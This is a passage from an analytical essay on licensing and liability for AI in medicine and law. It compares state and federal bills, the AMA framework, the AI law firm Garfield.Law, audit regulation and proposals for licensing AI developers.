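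Bergman's example is an AI system that provides primary care at a rural health centre. It would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would last one or two years and cover a defined scope in that setting, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone.

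The examination is the least useful part of this proposal. A model's marks are weaker evidence of its other skills than a graduate's are, and none of the exam's three steps includes a consultation, even with an actor. Leading models would probably beat the median easily, so the requirement would keep few of them out. The supervised period would provide much better evidence, and tying the licence to one setting would allow for the kind of variation between hospitals seen in the performance of Epic's sepsis model.

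Bergman's plan would be hard to carry out in the rural example, a centre that has lost most or all of its physicians, because it requires clinicians to review the early cases and take over those outside the system's scope. Doctors elsewhere could review cases by video or from records, but they could not physically examine a patient with chest pain. Bergman also wants institutions to test systems on their own patients, and such a centre is unlikely to have the staff for that.

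### The Cicero Institute's bill

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model state bill that licenses companies. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, founded the institute. Version 2.0 of the bill appeared in August. Version 2.1 followed on 25 September with the same central terms, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical essay by the physician Azra Bihorac.

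The bill creates a class of health care provider called the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The licence holder is a "corporate or legal entity". All fully autonomous services would need a licence. Most tools that only advise would not, unless people rely on them in place of professional judgment in a critical or urgent condition. That exception could cover a general-purpose chatbot whose user asks about a sudden severe headache, which would go further than Illinois's therapy law. But the chatbot's maker can't know in advance which users are in danger, so it would be difficult to say when the chatbot needed a licence.

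The director of the state's licensing division would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and 90 more to decide, or 120 if an ethics committee has to review the company's research. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence, provided one of its officials has sworn that it meets the minimum requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. In version 2.0, the provisional licence lasts until the director decides, up to a maximum of 90 days.

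The rule is less reckless than it may sound, because a false oath would be perjury and the licence is short. Still, a system could start treating patients before anyone outside the company had checked it. Utah's AI office already has about 40 pilot proposals. If one director received 40 complete applications at once, the bill would require a decision roughly every two days. A deadline makes sense when an agency is lazy, but an overwhelmed agency would grant licences without having time to review the applications, much as overwhelmed journals reject papers unread.

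New restrictions would be hard to adopt. A rule that materially limits what licensed companies may do, or that creates a new barrier to entry, needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board, which is six of its nine members. The governor appoints the members and can dismiss them at any time. Four must be licensed health professionals, one represents the public and four have expertise in fields such as AI, engineering or ethics. Any four members can therefore block a new limit, but loosening an existing one doesn't require a two-thirds vote. To adopt a restriction, the director must also produce substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that no milder rule would deal with it.

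During the two-year provisional period, the director can limit a company to certain counties or conditions, cap how many patients it serves, or require physicians to confirm a number of its decisions. The geographic and volume caps do not apply to patients who live in an area short of doctors, have several chronic illnesses, or are terminally ill, as long as a physician refers them or vouches for their need. Many of the sickest patients could therefore use a system while the state was still restricting it for others.

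Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither passed. The Iowa version, House Study Bill 766, already made a company the licence holder. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which distributes model bills to state legislators, has posted the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a member's draft, which is not yet official policy. Bihorac expects similar proposals in more states in 2027 and cites a STAT report that lobbyists are organising campaigns in several of them.

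### Authorising a task

The American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework on 13 October. Bihorac quotes its principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework poses four questions about which tasks a system may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines it as permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

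The distinction is partly a matter of wording, because the licences that Bressman and Bergman propose also cover only listed functions. The Cicero bill differs much more in practice, because its licence makes the company a health care provider with its own relationship to patients and a claim to payment from insurers. The licence also prevents other licensing boards from restricting the service.

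In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a way to authorise functions by dividing autonomy into five levels, from supplying information (A0) to managing care adaptively (A4), and assigning a level to each combination of task and action. At A2, the system prepares orders and a person must approve each one before it goes out. At A3, the system acts within set limits without case-by-case approval. On this scale, Utah's pilot is at A2 in phase one and would be at A3 afterwards. A hospital could leave blood-pressure renewals at A3 while moving blood thinners back to A2. Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional and that their examples don't show that delegation is safe.

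Congress has a simpler proposal before it, the Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced in January 2025. It would let an AI system prescribe if state law authorised the system and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Bressman and colleagues point out that the bill would allow prescriptions without human sign-off. It adds no examination, supervised period or disciplinary process, so all of that would depend on the FDA and the state. It would also leave out companies that want to avoid the FDA, whereas the Cicero bill has a class of licence for services that do not rely on FDA clearance.

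| Proposal | Licence holder | Test | Supervisor | Who faces sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman | The AI system | Set competencies, repeated yearly | Accredited centres, then hospital committees | The system, with developers liable as autonomy grows |
| Bergman | The AI system, for one setting | Human median in medical examinations, then supervised cases | Reviewing clinicians, then the institution | The system at renewal, with the institution also responsible |
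| Cicero bill | The company | Benchmarks based on a prudent human clinician | State director and the company's medical director | The company |
| Healthy Technology Act | None, but the system may prescribe | FDA review | Left to state law | Left to state law |
| AMA framework | None in the medical sense, since it authorises a function | Evidence for that function | Depends on the task | Developer, health system or physician, by what each controls |

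### Who answers for a bad renewal

If a licensed system renews lisinopril for the patient with failing kidneys, the Cicero bill lets the state investigate, demand records and discipline the company. The company must name a responsible official, who accepts legal papers and need not be a clinician, and a physician as medical director. Appointment alone does not make the medical director liable for what the system does. Both can be questioned about procedures, but neither made the judgment about the patient, so the signature assumption fails.

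Bihorac's main objection is that a physician's licence binds someone who can explain a choice, while the bill's licence binds a company that can only pay a fine or lose permission to operate. She helps govern AI in her health system, practises medicine and trains doctors, so she has both relevant experience and a professional stake in the answer. A supporter can reply that software records are better than a doctor's memory. The bill requires companies to keep a snapshot of every version for two years so that the state can replay a decision.

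The reply would be strong if not for one exception, which lets the company leave out of the snapshot any components it cannot access, "such as general purpose large language models". If a company rents its model, as many do, the state could replay every part of the system except the model that made the decision. Two years is also a short time to keep the snapshot. The company must carry insurance for as long as patients can sue, plus a year, so in some states it would have to keep the insurance longer than the snapshot. A contract requiring the model's owner to keep old versions would fix this, and a state could make such a contract a condition of the licence.

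Bressman's scheme better handles the assumption that judgment is human. Clinicians on a hospital committee would have approved the system for local use and could explain why. Under the AMA's approach, officials could also trace a bad renewal to whoever permitted the system to do that task. Both approaches replace the question "why did you renew this drug?" with "why did you let the system renew it?", which a person can honestly answer.

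### What suspension does to software

Suspending a doctor keeps her from patients, costs her income and may teach her something. Suspending an AI system can stop every copy within minutes, which protects patients more completely. The company loses the income, and its engineers would have to correct the system. A good suspension order would require them to show that the repair works before the system returns to use.

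Stopping every copy also leaves every patient without the service at once. When a board suspends one rural doctor, her few thousand patients have to look elsewhere. A system that serves a whole state may be its patients' only source of renewals, and the state will probably have licensed it because doctors were scarce. The regulator would then hesitate to suspend it over anything short of a disaster. Cicero's bill requires a closure plan that includes transferring records to another custodian within 72 hours, but the plan does not have to supply clinicians.

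Milder sanctions are therefore more useful than suspension. Bressman's digital board could order a patch, and Liu and Liu would withdraw one action and let the system continue the others. In the lisinopril case, the state could require a doctor's approval for patients without a recent kidney test. This would address the fault without affecting most patients, and it is more precise than any restriction a board could place on a careless doctor.

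### Is a new version the same licensee?

A doctor who takes a course remains the same licensee, but when a company replaces the model behind its service, the old test results can no longer be assumed to apply. Licensing schemes deal with this unevenly.

Under Bressman's annual test, a new version could go untested for most of a year. Bergman licenses a particular model and wants continuing monitoring, which should catch some changes. Renewal, however, may come only every two years. A Cicero licence would survive a change of model because the company holds it. The bill confines the company to the specifications and performance it submitted, so a large change might put it outside its permitted scope. No clause requires a new version to pass the tests before it treats patients. The company reports on performance once a year, and the director may suspend it if the data show "model drift".

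Proving that a system meets the bill's benchmark, the performance of a "reasonably prudent" human clinician, would also take many reviewed cases. Suppose doctors' renewals harm one patient in 1,000, and the state wants to keep out a system that is twice as dangerous. In 10,000 reviewed cases, a system as safe as the doctors would harm about ten people and the dangerous one about 20. If the state licensed only systems with 12 harms or fewer, it would admit the dangerous one about 4% of the time and refuse about a fifth of the systems as safe as doctors.

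At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about three months of one doctor's working time. A company could do that once, but if it replaced the model every quarter, the reviews would occupy the doctor full time, and some harms would surface only after the next version was released. A more practical rule would let a company run each new version on stored cases before release and review by hand only the decisions that changed. A regulator could then tie each licence to a specific version and still let companies improve their products.

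The supporters' best argument is that regulators could check a licensed AI system more closely than the doctor it replaced. After licensing, clinicians mostly take courses and sit occasional knowledge tests, and nobody routinely reports their clinical results to a licensing board. Bressman and Bergman would require such reports for software, though regulators would have to enforce the requirement.

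### One system for every clinic

The Cicero bill has no rule against licensing two companies that rent the same model, even if one is meant to check the other's prescriptions. Liu and Liu propose controls for AI systems that interact, but such controls could be difficult to apply when companies keep their suppliers secret. A regulator could at least require each applicant to name its underlying model.

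The effort assumption also no longer holds, because one licence can cover an unlimited number of patients. A cap on patient numbers, which the Cicero bill allows during the provisional period, is a reasonable substitute. The bill also requires insurance to reflect the number of patients, but its example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, which looks like an ordinary doctor's policy. Three successful $1 million claims would exhaust that coverage, and a system that repeats one error across a state could harm far more than three people before anyone noticed.

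### Who pays

Bergman would fund a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight through fees from developers, much as industry fees partly fund the FDA. Cicero's bill also relies on fees. Fees spare taxpayers the cost and pay for the regulator's staff, but an office that depends on them may become reluctant to lose its largest applicants.

Cicero sees payment for care as one of the main reasons to license AI systems. According to its bill, AI companies without a licence depend on patients' own money or on sales to existing providers. Under the bill, private insurers could not refuse to cover a necessary service solely because a licensed AI company delivered it, and state health programmes would by default pay fixed sums or pay for results. A fixed sum per patient removes the incentive to order needless tests, but it also rewards a company for referring fewer people to specialists, which a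 regulator would have to watch for.

Patients would bear part of the cost of mistakes. During the provisional period, the bill caps damages for losses such as pain and suffering if the company substantially complies with it, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. Patients could still recover medical bills and lost wages in full. The cap would apply when the state knows least about the system's safety. Cicero argues that the cap encourages companies to enter the market. If so, the state could compensate patients itself, since the public would benefit from what is learned in the trial.

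### Who would write the standards

Supporters of licensing disagree about which government should test AI. Bergman would discourage states from certifying clinical competence and have Congress bind them to a federal standard. He would leave supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage to the states. This is sensible because few states could assemble the expertise to evaluate a frontier model. Cicero asserts that states have authority over the practice of medicine and can act sooner. Its bill would have a state accept companies already licensed in a similar state, usually without a new provisional period, unless the other state's rules were materially weaker. This would give companies a reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest.

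Even an expert regulator would lack an agreed standard. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that nobody knows what accuracy is good enough for a sepsis tool. He also expects hospitals to face rules that vary by state for the next one to two years. Bressman thinks states that experiment with licensing should set clear standards themselves "rather than letting model developers set the terms". That is a real risk when the developer has the data and the engineers and benefits from a 90-day deadline.

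Every group with a detailed proposal also has something to gain. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a memo on the January version, promises "legal certainty for investors" and openings for startups that don't want to wait years for federal clearance. The institute's complaint that doctors use safety rules to protect their income is fair but incomplete. Bihorac notes that the damages cap and the two-thirds vote protect AI companies' income. The AMA represents the doctors whom autonomous systems would compete with, and Owens describes it as adamant that AI can't replace them. Bressman and Bergman have a less obvious stake, but the accredited centres in Bressman's plan would probably include university health systems like Penn's.

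These interests are a good reason to make the test data public, even though they don't show that anyone is wrong. People with no stake in the outcome could then check a company's claims. Bihorac also asks for independent measurement on patients like those who will use the service, with the results published before a state grants the licence.

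## Can responsibility rest with organisations instead of individuals?

Organisations can take on much of the responsibility for AI judgments. Some law firms and all large audit firms already work this way, but their regulators also require a named person who can be penalised.

Under entity regulation, a regulator licenses and disciplines the organisation that provides a service, as well as or instead of the individual. The firm applies for authorisation, and the regulator examines its owners, finances and procedures. The firm names officers who deal with the regulator, insures itself against client claims, keeps records of its work, and can lose its right to trade.

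Making organisations responsible splits the person assumption in two. The firm holds the credential and its officers answer the questions, and none of them needs to have formed the judgment. An officer who never saw a client's case can still explain why the firm let software handle it and how it checked the results. As with licences for AI systems, the independence assumption remains a problem, because two authorised firms can rent the same model.

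### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a user uploads the invoice and any contract, and the system checks whether the claim is in time and the debtor looks solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can issue a claim, respond to the defence and prepare the documents for trial.

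Approval took eight months. The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. It also needs the client's approval for each step. That gives the client control over the case, but it is a weak check on accuracy, because a client who can confirm the facts probably can't judge the law.

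Named solicitors are accountable for everything Garfield's system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Philip Young, a solicitor and co-founder, as both head of legal practice and head of finance. The head of legal practice must take reasonable steps to keep the firm within the rules and must report serious breaches. Young is also the chief executive, so he has a lot to lose by reporting Garfield's failures. This overlap of roles is common in small firms, but Garfield's system could repeat one mistake across thousands of claims, which most small firms could not do.

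The register also shows that the licence is broad. It covers litigation, appearing in court and probate, and its published terms are general and don't mention AI. The ban on case law and the client's approval of each step are features the SRA checked before authorising the firm. If Garfield changed them, the SRA would presumably have to rely on its general rules and continuing supervision.

The firm must carry insurance of at least £3 million for each claim, which is far more than any single small debt. But insurers may sometimes treat related claims as one, and £3 million would then cover only 300 clients who had each lost £10,000 to the same software error.

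### What has happened since

Young at first monitored every document the system generated, and planned to later check only a sample chosen by risk. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that in April 2026 a lawyer was still checking documents drafted by a language model before they went out. Young told Thomas that his lawyers rarely change anything, and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

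He has a commercial reason to think so, and rare corrections don't prove him right. A lawyer who changes one document in 200 may be catching the one that would have lost the case. Garfield could settle the question by publishing how many of its lawyers' changes improved a document and how many made it worse.

Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer, was suing a hospitality business over unpaid fees, and the business had hired a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim. After three hours, Wandsworth County Court awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She had paid Garfield about £400 in fees, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. Garfield handled the case up to the trial, then instructed a junior barrister to argue it. One win is little evidence of how often its clients succeed,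 but it shows that Garfield's preparation can hold up against professional lawyers.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. It follows fixed decision paths that its staff wrote from the immigration rules, so Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* does not count it as AI. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, told Thomas that the irreplaceable human lawyer is "no longer a regulatory assumption". He also doubts that complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment.

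England is better prepared for those disputes than Lund's worry suggests. Individual and small-business clients can complain to the Legal Ombudsman about a firm's service, and the ombudsman can order the firm to pay up to £50,000 without finding any individual lawyer at fault. The gap is in discipline, because if no solicitor read the document, the SRA can ask only how the firm came to send it unread.

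Individuals are still responsible for their work elsewhere in the profession. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal, and an SRA executive director stressed that people remain responsible whether or not they used AI.

### Arizona's law businesses

Most US states forbid non-lawyers to own a law firm or share its fees, so that investors can't push lawyers to put profit before clients. Arizona's supreme court abolished its version of the rule from January 2021 and now licenses businesses with non-lawyer owners. A committee first examines each application, including the background of anyone who holds at least 10% of the business. The business must also appoint an Arizona lawyer to oversee compliance.

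The court has issued more than a hundred of these licences. In 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by the accounting firm KPMG and another set up by Eudia, a legal AI company.

Under an Arizona licence, lawyers still provide the legal services, and the state can discipline both them and the business. The licence does not let software practise law. Arizona has therefore changed who may own a firm but still assumes that a person gives the advice. Thomas found in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising AI-enabled firms, although Arizona and Utah were opening up to technology-based models.

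### Auditors answer twice

Auditors, who check a company's accounts for its shareholders, have long worked under a version of entity regulation. A large audit may involve dozens of staff, so the partner who signs it cannot have made every judgment herself. In the UK, the company appoints the firm, and a partner signs the report in her own name on the firm's behalf. The regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, can penalise both the firm and the partner.

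In 2023 the UK's Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company that had collapsed in 2018. It also fined the lead partner £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years.

Two levels of responsibility suit AI well, because they separate careless use from bad design. If an audit tool misses a fraud, the regulator can ask the partner why she relied on it in that case and ask the firm why it approved the tool. The firm needs evidence to answer, but in June 2025 the council reported that the six largest UK firms did not formally measure how their automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality.

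### Dividing the liability

Professional discipline protects future clients, while liability determines who compensates those already harmed. In October 2026 the AMA published a brief that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy it. Each would answer according to its authority, its information and its ability to prevent the harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

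The lisinopril case shows how this could work. The developer decided that the system would renew the drug without a kidney test. The clinic could have connected its laboratory records but didn't. The medical director, who never saw the case, had little information about it but could decide whether to use the system at all. On these criteria, most of the responsibility would fall on the developer and the clinic, and some on the director. If a physician had seen the test result and approved the renewal anyway, most of the responsibility would be hers.

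Contracts can undo such a division. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's brief also targets clauses that shift the cost of claims from vendors to their customers. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warns in Medical Brief that the parties may blame one another, leaving the patient to work out whom to sue.

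In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and organisations that require staff to use a particular product would be responsible for its errors.

The last of these is the most useful, because it puts liability on whoever took away the doctor's choice. The protection is weaker than it looks, since the vendor writes the instructions. If they tell clinicians to verify every output, a doctor who skips one check has not used the product as intended. The proposal also serves the AMA's members. Hospitals likewise prefer to put the burden on developers, and device makers are urging the Food and Drug Administration not to add monitoring that ignores a product's actual risk.

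*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises a proposal covering medicine, law and finance. Organisations that build or deploy AI for professional advice would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, identify conflicts of interest, keep records, provide human oversight and pay for foreseeable harm. Garfield already does much of this because the SRA requires it. A general-purpose chatbot that gives a tenant legal advice is not subject to comparable rules.

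### Should AI developers be professionals?

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, instead considers AI developers and asks whether courts should judge them as they judge doctors. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a malpractice case it may ask only whether the professional departed from the field's customary practice. Choi thinks the law should reserve the more lenient malpractice standard for work that requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and is essential to society.

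AI development did not clearly meet the last condition in 2024, so Choi recommends strict liability for now. Developers would pay for the harm their systems caused even if they had taken every precaution. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, courts would move to the malpractice standard where experts disagree, and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree on a baseline.

Strict liability would help the lisinopril patient, who would have to prove that the renewal caused her illness but not that anyone was careless. The later stage is riskier because, if developers customarily released new versions without testing them on old cases, a court that applied the malpractice standard could not call the custom itself negligent. Developers would then have one of the main powers of a self-governing profession, the power to define good work, without being subject to licensing or discipline.

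In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) object that corporations exist partly to shield people from personal liability. They propose a new licensed profession with the working title of AI Architect. The law would require an architect to sign off certain systems during development and deployment, and again after substantive changes. She would carry insurance, and a court could strike her off. Her professional duties would override her employer's wishes, and the employer could not lawfully dismiss her for carrying out those duties. They found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must carry such insurance, and that all 69 protect health, safety or rights.

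Like overloaded reviewers, an architect might well be blamed for a failure she couldn't prevent. She would at least have more time, since she would approve each version of a system once and could spend weeks on it, while a doctor who approves 1,000 renewals a day has seconds for each. But a board can discipline an architect fairly only if competent architects agree on what she should have checked, and they don't yet agree on this for systems that give open-ended advice.

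In the Law Gazette in 2023, Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman proposed regulating everyone who develops AI for pay, based on what they do instead of their job title. Their model is British finance, where regulators supervise both firms and individuals. A case from that industry shows how supervising both can work for software. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620. He hadn't written the software, but he could explain what he had done to check on those who did, and the regulators found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly.

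The proposals would treat the lisinopril patient differently:

| Proposal | Who would answer | What the patient would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AMA brief | Developer, clinic or physician, by what each could control | Which of them could have prevented the harm |
| Duties on organisations | Whoever built or deployed the system | That the harm was foreseeable |
| Choi, for now | The developer | That the system caused the harm |
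| Choi, later | The developer | Carelessness, or a departure from customary practice |
| AI Architect | The architect who signed off, and her insurer | That the architect fell below her profession's standard |

### When a fine is a business expense

The Carillion fine was about 0.7% of the roughly £3 billion that KPMG's UK firm took in during 2023. The partner's ten-year exclusion probably ended their career. The main threat to the firm came from Carillion's liquidators, who sued for £1.3 billion and settled for an undisclosed sum.

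A company that treats a fine as a cost will multiply it by the chance of getting caught. If a repair costs £2 million and regulators discover one such fault in ten, the fine has to exceed £20 million before the repair is cheaper. English law allows fines that large, since the SRA can fine a firm with Garfield's type of licence up to £250 million. Penalties for each violation, like those in Illinois's therapy law, also grow with the number of clients, which partly makes up for there no longer being a limit on how many judgments anyone can produce.

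The authorisation is harder to withdraw from a larger firm. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after a criminal conviction over shredded documents from its client Enron. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only four very large firms remained, and regulators could hardly remove another without leaving big companies short of auditors. A regulator would hesitate to suspend a statewide AI system for the same reason.

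### Pressure on professional judgment

Many US states have rules against the corporate practice of medicine, which stop businesses from employing doctors to treat patients or from controlling their clinical decisions. Investors often work around these rules by having a doctor own the practice on paper while a management company runs the offices, staff and billing and takes much of the revenue.

On 2 May 2026 the FSMB approved a report, summarised in Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, on outside influence over doctors' judgment. The FSMB wants doctors who own practices to show that they really take part in care and control clinical policy, hiring and the distribution of money. It treats time limits that prevent adequate care as evidence of improper interference. It also wants enforcement aimed at "the entities and individuals responsible for structuring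 and enforcing such arrangements", so that employed doctors don't take most of the blame. The report, like the FSMB's other policies, is not binding on states.

If applied to AI, the rule on time limits would cover a company that gives a doctor 29 seconds to check each renewal, but not one that employs no doctor for the task. The second company can set the software's threshold for refusing a renewal wherever it likes, without having to pressure anyone. Corporate-practice rules depend on a doctor who may resist her employer, and autonomous AI removes her. A regulator could restore some of the protection by requiring the company to record who set each threshold and why, and to have a clinician who is protected from dismissal approve it.

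A state could also apply the existing rules directly. In March 2026 New York's attorney general announced a settlement with a company that provided health care in a county jail, after finding that it had practised medicine illegally by controlling medical decisions. A company whose software makes the decisions controls them more completely, so it would need an exemption like Utah's waiver or the company licence in the Cicero bill.

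### Repairing every case at once

The best argument for putting responsibility on organisations is that they can correct a system for every client. If Garfield miscalculated the deadline for a type of claim, its engineers could fix the rule once and search the firm's records for every client it had affected. Striking off Young would neither fix the rule nor identify those clients. By comparison, feedback to individual clinicians improves their practice only modestly.

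TSB could pay its customers £32.7 million in compensation, which none of its managers could have done. An organisation can also answer for a mistake after the person who made it has left, as long as it keeps its records.

A firm that finds an error in old cases has a reason to fix it without telling anyone, because each affected client could bring a claim. Its licence should therefore oblige it to search for affected clients and inform them, and a named officer should risk losing her right to practise if she hides the results. This personal risk matters more than the size of the fine, since she can't pass a suspension on to customers or shareholders.

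### What remains of self-governance

Self-governing professions have tended to lose power when responsibility moved to firms. After Enron, Congress moved oversight of public-company auditors from the profession's own bodies to a new board, on which only two of the five members may be accountants. English solicitors once answered to the Law Society, their own association. Since 2007 the Solicitors Regulation Authority has regulated them separately, under a Legal Services Board created by statute.

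The professions keep some of their role. Garfield's head of legal practice has to be a lawyer, and so does the person who oversees compliance in an Arizona law business. Courts still ask doctors what a competent doctor would have done. A profession can strike off its own members, so the named officer risks losing the right to practise. But the profession no longer decides alone who may enter, because the entrant is a company and a regulator will judge its finances and software as well as its professional standards.

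Medical boards could try to regulate firms directly. The FSMB asks them to consider whether registering management companies would help oversight, and a board could extend the idea to companies that provide AI care. Doctors would then decide whether to admit their competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In the resulting case, the US Supreme Court held in 2015 that antitrust law applies to a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates, unless the state actively supervises it. A medical board that refused to register an AI clinic would face the same challenge, so state officials would have to review its refusals.
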